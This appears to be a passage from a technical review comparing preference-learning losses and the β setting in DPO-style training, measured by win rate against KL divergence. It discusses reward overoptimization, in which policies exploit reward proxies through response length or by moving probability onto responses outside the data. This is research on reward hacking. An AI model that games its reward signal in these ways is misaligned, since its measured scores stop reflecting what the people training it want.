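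The win rate rose and then fell under every loss as the policy moved away from the reference model. The peaks were similar in height and came at similar KL divergences, but at different values of β. The squared and truncated quadratic losses did best with a β near 1, while most others did best nearer 10. In a second comparison, with Google's PaLM 2 as judge, the losses again performed about equally, and choosing β well mattered more than choosing the loss.

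The expansion around zero explains only part of the difference in β. It predicts that the log-sigmoid loss needs twice the β of the squared loss, but the actual ratio was ten. It also gives the exponential and squared losses the same strength, yet the exponential loss behaved more like the log-sigmoid. Many of the gaps must therefore have been large enough for the tails of the losses to matter.

These results also can't rule out small differences between the losses. Each win rate in the first comparison came from 256 prompts, so its standard error is about 3 percentage points when the policies are evenly matched. The prompts came from the training set, so the comparison doesn't show how the losses affect responses to new prompts.

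*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu et al., 2024) compared the log-sigmoid, squared and hinge losses on summaries of Reddit posts. The experiments used Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven values of β, and GPT-4 judged the summaries. With all three losses, the win rate again rose and then fell. When regularization was weak, most runs reached their best win rate within the first quarter of an epoch, so training for only one epoch did not prevent overoptimization.

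The log-sigmoid and hinge losses performed similarly. At the same β, the squared loss kept the policy closer to the reference model and led to less overoptimization, with almost none for the largest model. But the same β doesn't mean the same strength of regularization, so this difference may not be an advantage of the squared loss itself. Tang and colleagues' results suggest that DPO with a higher β would also have stayed closer to the reference model.

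The results also fit a formula that *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* introduced for separate reward models. Writing k for the square root of the KL divergence, the predicted win rate is

k × (a - c × log k),

where a and c are constants fitted to the data. It rises until log k reaches a/c - 1 and then falls. The typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence itself, but a quadratic in k did about as well. The fit shows that the two kinds of training decline in a similar way, not that they decline for the same reason.

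Rafailov and colleagues also measured how well response length alone predicted the scores implied by each policy. Length explained more of the variation in scores for the smallest model than for the larger ones, and more under tight KL budgets than under loose ones. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a model with little room to change learns simple features first. This complicates the case for restraining the scores, because a strongly regularized policy may depend more on length even though it has changed less. Correcting for length didn't prevent overoptimization.

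Within each model size, the reward model's ranking accuracy on preference pairs had no clear relationship with the policy's win rate. This result, the summary experiment of Zhu and colleagues, and the video experiment in *SoliReward* all indicate that accuracy is a poor way to choose the loss least prone to exploitation.

### Different scales or different rewards

These results may mean that the loss matters mainly because it sets the size of the scores, which a developer can offset by adjusting the KL penalty. The similar curves in Tang and colleagues' experiments support this reading, but the mathematics does not guarantee it. Gaikwad places DPO, IPO and SLiC-HF in separate algebraic classes, so no choice of β turns one into another at every score gap.

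Overoptimization also has a source that no change to the loss curve can remove. A loss that depends only on score gaps does not constrain the score of a response that appears in no pair. Rafailov and colleagues consider three possible responses and two contradictory votes, each preferring a different one of the first two responses to the other. The DPO loss is equally low for a policy that splits its choices between these two and for one that always writes the third, which appears in neither comparison. In a small simulated task, the log-sigmoid, squared and hinge losses all moved probability onto sequences outside the data. A separate reward model has a similar weakness, since its score for an unfamiliar response depends on how the network generalizes.

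The other reading is that the loss changes which responses the reward model prefers. This happens in the length example, where the linear loss misranks a fifth of the pairs and the log-sigmoid loss ranks them all correctly, a difference that rescaling the rewards can't remove. Best-of-N sampling tests this more cleanly than reinforcement learning because the scale of the rewards doesn't affect which response is selected. NormBT's better selections in that test must therefore have come from a different ranking, though NormBT reweights pairs by distance and doesn't change the loss function's curve.

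Scale better explains the direct comparisons, since the losses reached similar peaks once β could vary. But those policies all started from a reference model that limited how far they could move, and summarization may offer few shortcuts. The second explanation is more plausible for separate reward models trained on sparse or biased data, where an unreliable gap can grow much larger than a reliable one.

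A researcher could separate the two by training scalar-head reward models with the log-sigmoid, hinge, squared and linear losses on the same gold-labelled pairs, then rescaling each model's scores to the same average gap. The researcher could then train policies against each model over a range of KL penalties and check whether the peaks in true reward still differ. A search in early December 2026 found no published experiment of this kind.
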